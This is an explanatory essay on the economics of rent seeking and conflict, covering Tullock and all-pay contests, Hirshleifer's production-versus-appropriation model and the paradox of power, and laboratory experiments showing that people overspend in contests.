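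A limit on attempts keeps players from spending the whole prize. In the version where players can return to an earlier design, the share of the prize they spend equals the probability that at least two of them find a design above the threshold. If only one does, it wins without a serious rival, and if none does, the best of the rejected designs wins. With two firms, a cost of 5 and at most ten prototypes each, each firm fails to reach the threshold about a quarter of the time, and together they spend about 57.

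Ozdenoren and Erkurt mention drug companies that screen compounds and AI laboratories that tune model designs as similar but not exact cases. Such a firm's earnings depend partly on the quality of what it finds, and more than one firm can profit.

### Which model fits

A politician may pass over the highest bidder because he cares about other things or can't compare the bids precisely. Baye and colleagues (1994) give both as reasons for using Tullock's formula. Hillman and Samet add that the all-pay auction suits prizes that go entirely to one side, such as the site of a government facility. It doesn't suit a regulator who compromises between producers and consumers and gives a little more to whichever side lobbies harder.

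The all-pay results can hold even when chance plays a large part in who wins. Two equal rivals already spend the whole prize between them at m = 2, when a firm that outspends its rival by 10 percent wins only 55 percent of the time. *Rent seeking and rent dissipation* (Alcalde and Dahm, 2010) extends this to rivals who value the prize differently. For any m of 2 or more, firms with values of 100 and 50 have an equilibrium in which together they spend 37.5 on average, as in the all-pay auction. *Contests with small noise and the robustness of the all-pay auction* (Ewerhart, 2017) gives conditions under which every equilibrium of a contest with a little chance leads to the same spending and gains as the all-pay auction.

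Chance matters more when the difference between efforts decides the contest. *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* shows that at most one contestant spends anything when chance plays a large or moderate part. The outcome resembles an all-pay auction only when chance plays a small part.

Spending records could help distinguish the models. In a Tullock contest with m = 1, equal rivals all spend the same amount, and each newcomer raises total spending. In an all-pay auction, equal rivals spend very different amounts, and newcomers leave average total spending unchanged.

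The loss also depends on how finely the official can rank the firms' spending. Suppose the official can only tell spending apart in steps of 20 and tosses a coin when two firms are on the same step. By the method in Baye and colleagues' 1994 paper, each firm then spends 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 with equal probability. Together they spend 80 on average, and each expects to gain 10. If the official couldn't tell any amount below 100 from nothing, neither firm would spend anything. Che and Gale mention that US lobbyists have to disclose what they spend on each issue before Congress. If disclosure lets politicians compare lobbyists more exactly, it would push the spending of equal rivals closer to the full value of the prize.

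## How do agents divide effort between producing and taking?

The value of an import licence doesn't depend on how much firms spend lobbying for it, but the two farmers' harvest shrinks with every hour they spend raiding. Hirshleifer's 1988 model describes the farmers' situation with four equations. Caruso works through them for two agents in *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*.

Each agent splits its resources, R, between productive effort, E, and fighting effort, F:

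R₁ = E₁ + F₁ and R₂ = E₂ + F₂

The productive efforts combine into a joint output, Y. In the simplest version they just add up:

Y = E₁ + E₂

The contest success function turns fighting efforts into shares of that output:

p₁ = F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ) and p₂ = 1 − p₁

Finally, each agent's income is its share of the output:

I₁ = p₁Y and I₂ = p₂Y

Everything the two farmers grow goes into one pool, and their fighting efforts alone determine each farmer's share. A farmer who puts no effort into fighting loses his whole crop if his neighbour puts in any. Garfinkel and Skaperdas suggest reading p₁ less abstractly, as both the fraction of his own crop that the first farmer defends and the fraction of his neighbour's crop that he seizes.

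Wittenberg, in *To Prey or Not to Prey?*, calls fighting effort "claiming", and his examples include registering title deeds, filing patents and lobbying for lower taxes. He thinks decisiveness, m, depends on a society's customs as well as its weapons. Better weapons raise it, while a strong belief in equality or a lack of good ways to store and transport wealth lowers it.

### Equal agents

An extra hour of fighting gives the first farmer a larger share of the harvest, but it also makes the harvest one sack smaller. He bears only part of that loss, because p₂ of the missing sack would have gone to his neighbour. He should keep adding hours until

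(rise in p₁ from one more hour) · Y = p₁

Under the ratio form, one more hour raises p₁ by m·p₁p₂/F₁. Substituting this into the condition gives

F₁ = m·p₂·Y, and for the second farmer F₂ = m·p₁·Y

In other words, each farmer's fighting effort equals m times the grain that his rival ends up with. If the two have equal resources, each gets half of a harvest of 2(R − F), so F = m(R − F), and

F/R = m / (m + 1)

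Suppose R is 100 hours and an hour of farming yields one sack. With m = 0.5, each farmer fights for 33 hours and they share a harvest of 133 sacks, so each gets 67. With m = 1, each fights for 50 hours and gets 50 sacks. The farmers who spent five of their ten hours on raiding and guarding were therefore in equilibrium at m = 1. Each would have twice as much grain if neither fought, but a farmer who alone cuts his fighting from 50 hours to 40 gets only 49 sacks. Wittenberg compares the game to a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of two people who each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off, except that here they can choose any degree of cooperation.

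With n equal agents, each fights for m times the grain that goes to all the others, which is m(n − 1)(R − F). This gives

F/R = m(n − 1) / (1 + m(n − 1))

When m = 1, ten farmers each spend 90 of their 100 hours fighting. Together they grow 100 sacks, and each ends up with 10.

These formulas hold however large m is. In a Tullock contest between two equal rivals, the basic formula fails above m = 2 because the contestants would rather drop out. In this model, a farmer who drops out loses his own crop. At m = 3, each of two farmers fights for 75 hours and gets only 25 sacks, but he would get nothing if he stopped fighting.

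Moving first doesn't help either. Hirshleifer tried a version in which one agent commits to its fighting effort before the other chooses, and Wittenberg reports that, to Hirshleifer's surprise, the solution was the same. At the equilibrium, a small change in one agent's effort leaves the other's best reply unchanged, so the first mover can't gain by trying to influence the other's choice.

The split also stays the same if both farmers become better at farming or fighting, so at m = 1 they still spend half their time fighting. If better ploughs double what every hour of farming yields, the harvest is worth twice as much to fight over, but each hour of fighting also means giving up twice as much of it. If better spears make every hour of fighting twice as effective for both, their shares of the harvest don't change.

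### The paradox of power

Now suppose that the first farmer has 140 hours and the second has 60, with m = 1. They fight equally and split the grain evenly, even though the first farmer is richer. Dividing F₁ = m·p₂·Y by F₂ = m·p₁·Y gives F₁/F₂ = p₂/p₁, so a farmer with the larger share must fight less. But a farmer who fights more gets the larger share, so both conditions hold only if they fight equally. Each spends m/(m + 1) times the average of their resources, or 50 hours, on fighting.

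Those 50 hours are 36 percent of the richer farmer's time and 83 percent of the poorer farmer's. The richer one grows 90 sacks and the poorer one grows 10, and each ends up with 50. Hirshleifer (1991) named this tendency in *The Paradox of Power* and explained it by the poorer side's stronger motive to fight. A farmer with few hours can add little to the harvest by working, but his neighbour has a lot of grain to take.

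The poorer farmer now has as much as his neighbour, but he hasn't gained, because he would have had 60 sacks if they had left each other alone. With m = 1, the poorer side does better under conflict than under secure property only if the richer side has more than three times its resources.

Incomes also stop being equal at that point. Garfinkel and Skaperdas give the general condition for equal incomes: the poorer agent's resources must be more than m/(m + 2) of the richer agent's. The limit is one fifth at m = 0.5, one third at m = 1 and three fifths at m = 3. Below the limit, the poorer agent wants to match its rival's effort but has too few resources, so it puts them all into fighting and produces nothing.

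If the richer farmer has 170 hours and the poorer one has 30, for example, and m = 1, the poorer farmer fights for all 30 hours and the richer one for about 47. The richer farmer gets 75 sacks and the poorer one gets 47, which is more than the 30 he could have grown. Hirshleifer called this the weak form of the paradox, since incomes are unequal but much less so than resources. Even the weak form fails if m is high enough. With 140 and 60 hours and m = 5, the richer farmer gets about 49 sacks and the poorer one 15, so the richer farmer has 2.3 times as many hours as the poorer one but ends up with 3.2 times as many sacks.

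Extreme inequality can also reduce conflict. The appropriation share is 50 percent when the farmers have 140 and 60 hours, 39 percent when they have 170 and 30, and 22 percent when they have 190 and 10. The farmer with 10 hours has little to fight with, so his neighbour needs few hours to hold him off. Wittenberg, who also lets the agents differ in their skill at producing and claiming, finds that losses are small when claiming achieves little or when one side is too weak to matter. Losses seem to be worst when claiming is effective and power is clearly but not extremely unequal. He suggests that societies coming out of authoritarian rule may be in this position, though he does not test this with data.

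Hirshleifer's examples of the paradox include the Vietnam War and the nomads who preyed on richer cities. These cases would also fit a contest over a fixed prize that mattered more to the poorer side. Laboratory experiments can hold the stakes equal, so they can test the paradox more directly.

### Why the better producer can end up with less

Suppose that both farmers have 100 hours, but the first grows four sacks an hour and the second grows one. With m = 1, the formulas in Garfinkel and Skaperdas give these results:

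| | Better farmer | Worse farmer |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of fighting | 42 | 83 |
| Sacks grown | 233 | 17 |
| Income if all grain is open to capture | 83 | 167 |
| Income if property is secure | 400 | 100 |

The worse farmer grows 7 percent of the grain and takes two thirds of it. Both farmers fight over the same harvest, but an hour of fighting reduces that harvest by four sacks if the better farmer does it and by only one if the worse farmer does. Each does what he is comparatively good at, so the usual economic argument for specialisation applies to taking as well as to producing.

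This weakens the motive to improve. If the farmers start out equal, each with an income of 50, and the first learns to grow four times as much, their joint income rises by 150. He gets 33 of that and his neighbour gets 117. If he had to give up 40 sacks to learn the new method, he wouldn't bother, although under secure property the method would be worth 300 to him.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas think that this helps explain why, for much of history, the people who lived best were kings, lords and knights, whose power came from force. They add that something similar may happen in modern organisations that do too little to restrain office politics, because an employee whose work is worth less gives up less by spending time lobbying the boss.

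### When agents need each other's work

The equal incomes and the irrelevance of starting resources both depend on assuming that total output is the sum of what each farmer produces separately. But in many kinds of production, each person's work is more useful when there is more of the other's, as when one farmer ploughs and the other sows.

Suppose output is (√E₁ + √E₂)² and the farmers again have 140 and 60 hours, with m = 1. The poorer farmer's work is now scarce, and at the equilibrium an extra hour of it adds about 3 sacks to the harvest, compared with 1.5 for the richer farmer's. The poorer farmer therefore spends less time fighting, 38 hours compared with 54. The richer farmer takes 58 percent of the harvest, so the paradox holds only in its weak form.

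Needing each other's work does not by itself make equal rivals more peaceful. If both farmers have 100 hours, they grow more under this formula than when their outputs simply add up, but each still spends 50 hours fighting. The work they give up by fighting is more valuable, but this is offset by the higher value of the harvest they fight over.

Production can sustain complete peace only if an unarmed agent can keep something. Hirshleifer pointed out in 1989 that the ratio form rules this out. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, studied contests in which peace is possible. According to Caruso's summary, peace requires that arms be fairly ineffective and that the two agents' work be about equally valuable at the margin. Complementary production can help meet the second condition.

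In the difference form, the first unit of fighting by either side raises its share by k/4. Both farmers have 100 hours, and the first is four times as productive as the second. If their crops are separate, they grow 500 sacks in peace and each gets 250. The less productive farmer's first hour of fighting wins him 125k sacks but loses him his half of the one sack he would have grown. He stays peaceful only if k is at most 0.004.

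Now suppose output is 5√(E₁E₂), so the farmers still grow 500 sacks in peace but neither can grow anything without the other. An hour away from the fields then reduces the harvest by about 2.5 sacks, whichever farmer takes it, and each farmer loses half of that. Neither wants to fight unless k is above 0.01, so weapons can be two and a half times as effective as when their crops were separate before peace breaks down.

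Between peace and mutual fighting, there is also an outcome in which only one farmer arms. If the crops are separate and k is 0.006, the worse farmer spends about 74 hours on arms and the better one spends none, because his farming time is too valuable to give up. Together they grow 426 sacks, and the armed farmer takes 260. Skaperdas concluded that cooperation is consistent with one side dominating the other. An observer who saw the unarmed farmer hand over most of the crop might mistake this for a peaceful arrangement.

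### When anarchy lasts

In the models so far, each farmer has a fixed number of hours, and only the output is at stake. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, considered fights over the resources that people produce with, such as land. His examples include gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, gold miners and claim jumpers, and animals that defend territories. Hirshleifer used "anarchy" to mean a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. He regarded it as a fragile kind of order.

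Anarchy is fragile because a rival with more land can fight harder and so win still more land. Suppose that two rivals spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting, and luck then gives one of them 10 percent more land. He can now put 10 percent more effort into fighting. At m = 0.5, this extra effort can hold a lead of only 5 percent, so the gap closes. At m = 2, it can hold a lead of 21 percent, so the gap widens until he has everything. Anarchy between the two can last only if m is below 1.

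Even below 1, the feedback makes fighting more attractive than m alone suggests. Once the land has settled into stable shares, the ratio of the rivals' holdings is

R₁/R₂ = (f₁/f₂) raised to the power m/(1 − m)

where f is the fraction of its resources that each side spends on fighting. The exponent is 1 at m = 0.5 but 9 at m = 0.9. If each rival keeps whatever he produces on the land he holds, two equal rivals spend m/(2 − m) of their resources on fighting, which is 33 percent at m = 0.5 and 82 percent at m = 0.9.

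Hirshleifer's other condition is that incomes stay above what people need to survive. If two rivals have 100 units of resources each and m = 0.9, each produces only 18. If an agent needs 25 to live, anarchy fails even though m is below 1. It may then give way to a hierarchy or to a formless state that Hirshleifer called "amorphy".

The limit on m depends on treating each side as a single decision-maker. In *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, Hausken (2006) studied groups whose members each decide how much to fight. A member who fights spends his own effort but shares the gains with the whole group, so he is tempted to leave the fighting to others. Hausken found that a mix of fighting and production can then remain stable even when m is above 1, although it becomes less stable as m rises. Whether anarchy between two tribes lasts may therefore depend on how well each tribe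 can make its members fight.

### Attack and defence

Hirshleifer's F covers both raiding and guarding, so his model can't show what happens when one of them becomes easier. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a success function that gives one side an advantage. Suppose the first farmer's barn is on a hill, so that with equal efforts he would get 80 percent of the grain. Both farmers have 100 hours and m = 1. He now fights for 33 hours and his neighbour for 67, and he gets two thirds of the harvest instead of half. Together they spend 100 hours fighting, the same as without the hill.

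The result is different if guarding has an advantage over raiding on both farms. *Swords or Plowshares?* (Grossman and Kim, 1995) distinguishes offensive weapons, used for taking property, from fortifications, which protect against those weapons. It focuses on the possibility of an equilibrium in which nobody has offensive weapons and everyone's property is completely secure.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that each farmer first builds a fence, which his neighbour can see before deciding whether to raid. If the fence took H hours to build, a neighbour who raids for G hours gets a share qG/(qG + H) of the grain behind it. Here q is the strength of an hour of raiding relative to an hour of fence-building. The first hour of raiding wins about q/H of the grain and costs the raider a sack that he could have grown himself. It doesn't pay if

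H ≥ q × (grain behind the fence)

When q is 1/4, a farmer who spends 20 of his 100 hours on his fence can grow 80 sacks, and the fence is just strong enough to protect them. Nobody raids, and the appropriation share is 20 percent, all of it for defence. When q is 1, he needs 50 hours of fencing to protect 50 sacks. Property is completely secure in both cases, but the farmers are much poorer when q is 1. This is one reason the relation between security and welfare is complex, as Grossman and Kim described it. A low rate of theft can mean that theft is difficult or that people put a lot of effort into preventing it.

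The order of decisions also matters. A fence deters raids because the neighbour sees it before he decides whether to raid. If neither farmer could see the other's defences in advance, neither could count on a stronger fence to deter a raid.

### Fixed prizes and harvests

*Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* (Hausken, 2005) compares this family of models with contests for a fixed prize. One difference is that a new agent in a production and conflict model brings his own resources, so he both produces and fights, while a new agent in a fixed-prize contest is only another rival.

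The table shows both cases for m = 1. Each farmer has 100 hours, and the fixed prize is worth 100.

| Agents | Harvest: fighting by each | Harvest: total output | Harvest: income of each | Fixed prize: effort by each | Fixed prize: expected gain of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 100 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 90 | 100 | 10 | 9 | 1 |

As the number of agents grows, each spends less on a contest for a fixed prize but more on fighting over the harvest. Contestants for a fixed prize spend less because their chance of winning falls. A farmer with many neighbours produces less because almost everything he grows will go to someone else. His income still falls more slowly than a contestant's gain from the fixed prize. At m = 1, his income falls in proportion to 1/n, while the contestant's gain falls in proportion to 1/n².

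The newcomer's effect on the total harvest depends on m. At m = 1, the third farmer brings 100 hours, but total fighting also rises by 100 hours, so the harvest stays at 100 sacks. At m = 0.5, going from two farmers to ten raises the harvest from 133 to 182 sacks. At m = 2, the same increase in farmers lowers the harvest from 67 to 53 sacks.

The effort spent on fighting can also far exceed the value of the prize. In the harvest model, total fighting effort divided by the remaining output is m(n − 1). Ten farmers with m = 1 spend 900 hours fighting over 100 sacks, nine times as long as they spent growing them. In the equilibrium of a fixed-prize contest, average spending never exceeds the prize, because contestants, unlike the farmers, can stay out without losing anything.

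Choosing the wrong model can therefore lead to bad advice. Hausken discusses a firm whose members compete for its earnings, and asks whether it should have an outside owner who produces nothing but also claims a share. If the earnings are a fixed sum, an outside owner can reduce total fighting, because the members have less left to fight over among themselves. If the members have to produce the earnings, the owner always adds to the waste in Hausken's model.

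Many real situations fall between the two. Hausken reports in a footnote that Hirshleifer suggested combining them by letting people either produce a good or compete for an extra, fixed amount of it. Suppose that two farmers with 100 hours each keep whatever they grow and also compete for 100 sacks of government grain, with m = 1. Each then spends 25 hours on the contest, so the appropriation share is 25 percent. If there is no government grain but everything they grow is open to capture, the share is 50 percent.

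## Do people fight as much as the models predict?

The contest formulas assume that people can work out what their rivals will spend and choose the best reply. Economists test this by having volunteers compete for small sums of real money. In the first such experiment, which Millner and Pratt published in 1989, people competed in pairs for $8 and faced a new opponent each round. It was a Tullock contest with m = 1, so in equilibrium each person would spend $2. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reports that they spent $2.24 on average.

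Later experiments mostly found a larger gap. Sheremeta compares 30 studies of equal rivals with m = 1, and in 28 of them people spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount. The median excess was 72 percent. An excess of that size raises the dissipation rate, D, from 50 to 86 percent with two contestants and from 75 to 129 percent with four, who together spend more than the prize is worth. In equilibrium, contestants never lose money on average, but in several of these studies they did.

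The excess tends to grow with the number of contestants. Lim, Matros and Turocy gave people 1,200 each to spend on a prize of 1,000, in groups of two, four or nine:

| Contestants | Predicted spending by each | Actual spending by each | Predicted D | Actual D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 325 | 50% | 65% |
| 4 | 188 | 302 | 75% | 121% |
| 9 | 99 | 326 | 89% | 293% |

People with eight rivals should have spent less than half as much as people with one, but they spent the same.

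The excess also depends on how much money the experimenters give participants. Sheremeta estimates that two randomly matched people who each have exactly the value of the prize to spend would spend only about 22 percent more than the equilibrium amount.

Sheremeta also reports significant overspending in all-pay auctions, although Potters, de Vries and van Winden did not find it in auctions with only two bidders.

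The models do better at predicting whether spending will rise or fall. A later review, *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018), concludes that most predictions of this kind hold. Total spending rises with the value of the prize and the number of contestants, and it falls when the contestants are unequal or when luck matters more.

### Differences between people

In one Tullock contest with m = 1, groups of four competed for a prize of 80, and the equilibrium amount was 15 per person. Average spending varied widely from person to person, and individuals also changed their spending from round to round. In data that Sheremeta presents in the 2018 review, almost 80 percent of participants spent more than the equilibrium amount, so a few reckless people do not account for the high averages.

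This variation makes spending records weaker evidence of which model fits a real contest. People in the laboratory spend unequal amounts in Tullock contests too, so very unequal spending among equal lobbyists would not show that the highest spender always wins.

Some of the differences in spending are related to personal traits. People who dislike risk or are especially averse to losses spend less. In an experiment by Price and Sheremeta, women spent 25 percent more than men, and people who called religion very important in their daily lives spent 26 percent less than others. Several studies find that people who have just won a round tend to spend more in the next one, although winning doesn't improve their later chances.

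### Why people overspend

Wrong guesses about rivals cannot explain most of the excess spending. When m = 1, someone who cares only about average winnings should never spend more than a quarter of the prize, whatever he expects the others to spend. Sheremeta and Zhang had groups of four compete for a prize of 120, and average spending was 43.8, although no guess could justify spending more than 30.

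People may instead make mistakes in choosing their own spending. If they choose partly at random, they will spend more when they have more to spend. Sheremeta tested this with groups of four who competed for a prize of 120, where the equilibrium was 22.5 each. People with 60 to spend averaged 29.3, and people with 40 averaged 21, close to the 30 and 20 that purely random choices would produce. But people did respond to the contest, since those who competed in pairs for a prize of 60 averaged only about 20 when they also had 60 to spend.

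Small budgets may also explain why two of the 30 studies found no significant overspending. In one, people could spend at most 20 on a prize of 72, and they spent 9.4 on average, below the equilibrium of 13.5. The other study fits this explanation less well. People could spend up to 24 on a prize of 32, so random choices would have averaged 12, but they spent 8.1 on average, almost exactly the equilibrium amount.

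Other evidence points to mistakes. Spending usually falls as people gain experience, though it stays above the equilibrium. Pairs who decide together spend 25 percent less than individuals. Sheremeta's later review adds that people overspend more if they are impulsive, as measured by a test of whether they check their intuitive answers. Overspending also costs the person who does it little. If four people compete for a prize of 100 and one doubles his spending from the equilibrium of 18.75 to 37.5 while the others stay at 18.75, his expected gain falls only from 6.25 to 2.5.

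Some people also seem to value winning itself. After 30 rounds with a prize of 120, Sheremeta asked participants to compete for a prize of zero. More than 40 percent still spent money, and those who spent more in this contest had tended to spend more in the earlier rounds. If winning itself is worth w, contestants compete for V + w, and equilibrium spending rises in proportion. Participants spent an average of 34.1 in the earlier rounds, compared with an equilibrium of 22.5, so w would have to be about 62 to account for the whole excess.

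The zero-prize test has weaknesses. Some people may have spent money because they thought the experimenter wanted them to, or because they were confused in both contests. A fixed w also can't explain the results of Lim and colleagues, because it would raise spending by the same percentage in groups of every size. To match their results, w would have to be 30 percent of the prize with two contestants and 230 percent with nine. Mistakes explain this pattern better, since someone who chooses at random does not cut back when there are more rivals.

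Another way to separate the explanations is to divide the prize in proportion to spending instead of giving it all to one person. Nobody then wins outright, and people can see the effect of each choice more clearly because luck no longer affects the result. Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy found that this brought spending closer to the equilibrium, but their experiment did not show whether the lack of a winner or the clearer feedback was responsible. In a more recent experiment by Cason and colleagues, people who shared the prize still spent about 30 percent more than the equilibrium amount, so a wish to be the winner cannot be the only cause.

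Spite may add to the excess. In an experiment by Mago and colleagues, 67 percent of participants behaved as if they cared about earning more than their rivals. But if contestants cared only about their lead over the average rival, each would spend V/n, for a total of V. Such spite would double spending in a contest between two people, but it could not produce the 293 percent that Lim and colleagues found with nine.

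People also tend to overrate small chances and underrate large ones. With two contestants, this would lower each one's spending from 25 to about 13 percent of the prize, so it can't explain why pairs overspend.

Outside the laboratory, lobbyists often seem to spend far less than their prizes are worth. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2020), in *Rent dissipation in share contests*, propose a single explanation for both patterns. In their model, contestants share a prize, and each extra unit of it is worth less to them than the one before. When m = 1 and each unit of effort costs 1,

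D = v′(V/n) · (n − 1)/n

Here v′(V/n) is the value of one more unit of the prize to someone who already has an equal share. If two people compete for a small prize and one more unit is worth 3 to each, D is 150 percent. If the prize is so large that one more unit is worth only 0.2, D is 10 percent.

This could apply to a contest over scarce water, but it explains the experiments less convincingly. Participants usually pay in the same money they can win, so an extra dollar of prize money should be worth about as much to them as a dollar they spend. Valuing each extra dollar less than the last also tends to make people risk-averse, and risk-averse people spend less in winner-take-all experiments.

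### When people can produce instead

In most of these experiments, people could only spend their money or keep it. In *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) tested a model in which people could also produce. They ran 24 experiments with 279 people, who played in pairs. Each person split an endowment between adding to a joint output and fighting over it. Some kept the same partner throughout, and others changed partners every round.

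Choices were much closer to the equilibrium than to full cooperation. Duffy and Kim (2003) summarise two further results in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*. People produced less when the success function favoured taking. Under some success functions, the partners' incomes also became less unequal than their endowments, which is the paradox of power. Hirshleifer expected this paradox to fail once decisiveness was high enough.

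When people departed from the equilibrium, they tended to cooperate more than it predicts. The departure was larger when partners stayed together, and in the sixteenth round than over the experiment as a whole. If one partner held back from fighting, the other tended to hold back too. Durham and colleagues think the pairs were learning to cooperate.

Mistakes could also push spending in different directions in the two kinds of game. Someone who chooses at random spends half of his endowment on average. If two people each have 100 to spend on a prize of 100, that is twice the equilibrium amount. But when equal agents choose between production and fighting, the equilibrium share spent on fighting is m/(m + 1), so half matches the equilibrium at m = 1 and is too low at m = 3. Random mistakes would not make two partners hold back together, though.

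People also came close to the equilibrium when attackers could see their victims' defences. In *An experimental test of a predator–prey model of appropriation* (Carter and Anderton, 2001), a defender first divided an endowment between production and defence. An attacker saw this choice and then divided a separate endowment between production and predation. In theory, as attack becomes more effective, the attacker should go from no predation to full predation and then to partial predation. Over eight rounds, choices clearly moved towards these predictions, mostly in the first few. It may have helped that attackers did not have to guess how strong the defences were.

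Duffy and Kim's own experiment was harder for the participants. In each of 30 rounds, ten people simultaneously chose whether to be producers or predators, and the producers also chose how much time to spend on defence. If everyone had produced full time, each would have earned $6 a round. In equilibrium, seven of the ten are predators and the producers spend 70 percent of their time on defence. The appropriation share is 91 percent, and people earn an average of about 54 cents a round.

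In the last ten rounds, the producers spent on average only 56 percent of their time on defence, and slightly more than seven people on average were predators. Most people switched between the two roles during the experiment. In two rounds of one session, everyone chose to be a predator, so nobody produced or earned anything.

Duffy and Kim then added an eleventh person, a ruler, who set the level of defence for all producers and earned the same as a producer. In the last ten rounds, rulers set this level at 79 percent on average, and fewer than one person in ten was a predator. The equilibrium income with a ruler is $1.20, more than twice as much as without one, although the appropriation share is still 80 percent. All three rulers sometimes lowered the level to 70 percent, hoping that everyone would keep producing, but they had little success.

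In *Can Foreign Aid Buy Investment?*, Bruner and Oxoby (2008) varied the strength of property rights in a two-person game and found that stronger rights reduced conflict and increased investment.

### Attackers and defenders

In a 2018 experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues, people who owned a prize at the start spent more defending it than others spent trying to take it. The experimenters attributed this to loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than failing to gain it. Loss aversion lowers spending in an ordinary contest, where people can lose only what they spend, but it can raise a defender's spending because the defender can also lose the prize. De Dreu and colleagues also found that defenders spent more than attackers. Empathetic and cautious people attacked less, but these traits did not explain how much people spent on defence.

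Chowdhury and Topolyan (2025), in *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma*, show that defenders may arm more heavily than attackers, even without loss aversion, if the defenders have to produce what they defend. In their model, an attacker who wins takes everything the defender has produced, while the attacker's own output is never at risk. Suppose the defender has 100 hours, an hour of work makes one unit of arms or of goods for either side, and m = 1. In equilibrium, the defender spends about 28 hours on arms and the attacker about 17, provided the attacker has more than 17 hours available. The defender arms more because he gives up less on average for each hour of arms than the attacker, who loses a full hour's output, whereas the defender might have lost that output anyway.

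Defenders who outspend attackers may therefore still be in equilibrium, depending on whether the prize is fixed, as in the 2018 experiment, or they have to produce it.

### Spending less than the equilibrium

People sometimes avoid most of the cost of a contest. In one experiment described in Sheremeta's 2013 survey, rivals who could talk to each other usually agreed to spend almost nothing. In experiments by Kimbrough and colleagues, people often settled a contest by tossing a coin, even when the loser was free to ignore the result.

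The formulas predict how much people would spend on conflict if they acted only from self-interest, which gives a benchmark for judging how much they actually fight. Actual spending can be higher or lower, even in a laboratory where the experimenter sets V, n and m, so it has to be measured by counting the hours and money people spend.

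## What separates wasteful conflict from efficient competition?

The hours and money rivals spend show how hard they compete, but not whether they wasted their effort. A firm that lobbies for an import licence and a laboratory that races for a patent may face the same calculation. *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* (Baye and Hoppe, 2003) identified conditions under which Tullock's contest matches common models of research tournaments and patent races. *Strategically Equivalent Contests* (Chowdhury and Sheremeta, 2012) explains that Baye and Hoppe called games equivalent when the players' expected payoffs depend on their efforts in the same way in each game.

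Hinnosaar (2018), in *Optimal Sequential Contests*, derives the result for a patent race. Each laboratory invests a sum x at the start and then makes the discovery at a constant rate of ax, so twice the investment gives it twice the chance in any short period. The first to succeed gets a patent worth V, and the others get nothing. If the laboratories discount future money at a rate r, the first of two laboratories expects to gain

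V · ax₁ / (ax₁ + ax₂ + r) − x₁

For very patient laboratories, r is close to zero and a cancels out. That leaves V · x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁, which is the Tullock contest with m = 1. If the patent is worth 100, each laboratory invests 25 and expects to gain 25, the same as each of the two firms that lobby for the licence.

Even ordinary selling can take this form. *Markets for Influence* (Menezes and Quiggin 2009) starts from earlier proofs that a Tullock contest is equivalent to a market in which buyers spend a fixed total and sellers choose how much to produce. Suppose buyers always spend 100 on flour, and two millers can each make it for 1 a sack. The price is 100 divided by the number of sacks, so each miller's share of the 100 equals his share of the sacks. Each makes 25 sacks, sells them for 2 each and earns a profit of 25.

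The lobbyists spend 50 in total, and so do the millers, but society would be better off if the lobbyists spent nothing and the millers spent more. If the millers made 100 sacks instead of 50, the extra 50 sacks would cost 50 to make, and buyers would value them at about 69.

The same change in the rules can therefore help in one case and hurt in the other. Hinnosaar finds that total effort rises if contestants act one after another and each sees the earlier efforts. With a prize of 100 and m = 1, four contestants spend a total of 75 if they act at once and about 91 if they take turns. Taking turns therefore leads millers to sell more flour at a lower price but lobbyists to waste more money.

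Contestants' spending may not show whether they help or harm each other. Suppose two laboratories learn from each other's work, so that each unit one spends is worth 0.4 units to the other. In Chowdhury and Sheremeta's analysis, each still invests 25, because it cannot control what its rival spends, but its expected gain rises from 25 to 35. If each unit instead did the rival 0.4 units of harm, each laboratory would still invest 25 but expect to gain only 15.

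### Where economists have drawn the line

In *Rent Seeking and Profit Seeking*, first published in 1980, Tullock's co-author James Buchanan (2008) treated rent seeking as behaviour that had always existed but had become more important because changes in institutions created new opportunities for it.

Suppose a town's two bakeries make large profits. If anyone may open a bakery, the profits attract a third baker, and the town gets more bread at a lower price. If the town allows only two bakeries, the third baker has to persuade the council to give him one of the licences, and his efforts don't produce any more bread. He wants the same profits in both cases. *The economic theory of rent seeking* (Tollison, 2012) summarises Buchanan's distinction between profit seeking, which creates new products and moves resources to more valuable uses, and rent seeking, which only uses resources up.

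Buchanan concluded that rent seeking is "directly related to the scope and range of governmental activity", in a passage reproduced in *Quotation of the Day* (2020) on the economics blog Cafe Hayek. This fits import licences, since more applicants for a fixed number of licences do not bring in more goods. But people also compete for fixed prizes without government involvement. Tollison mentions siblings competing for an inheritance (Buchanan's own example), employees competing for a promotion, and applicants to Harvard.

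Tollison doubts that such private rivalry is usually wasteful. Siblings who hope to inherit do things for their parents, and children who dream of playing professional basketball get exercise and fun from practising. But these benefits may be worth less than what people give up to compete. If two siblings together give up work worth 50 to make visits that their parents value at 20, and the visits have no other benefit, the family loses 30.

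Some attempts to influence government also create value. Samuels (2004), in *The Status of the Status Quo*, objected that a person who tries to change a law may be using resources productively. He thought that calling all such effort rent seeking favoured existing law and the people who benefit from it, and relied on an unstated value judgement about what counts as "productive".

In 1982, the trade economist Jagdish Bhagwati defined an activity as directly unproductive if it brings in income without producing goods, services or anything used to make them. The definition applies whether or not a government is involved, so it covers both lobbying for a licence and stealing grain.

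The word "directly" in Bhagwati's definition leaves open whether an activity eventually benefits society. Suppose that a licensing system prevents trade worth 40, and that importers without licences spend 25 on a successful campaign to abolish it. The campaign itself produces nothing, but society gains a net 15. If the licence holders also spend 25 to defend the system, and each side wins half the time, the average gain from abolition is 20 and the two sides spend 50, so society loses 30 on average. Bhagwati's definition covers the campaign in both cases, although society gains in the first and loses on average in the second.

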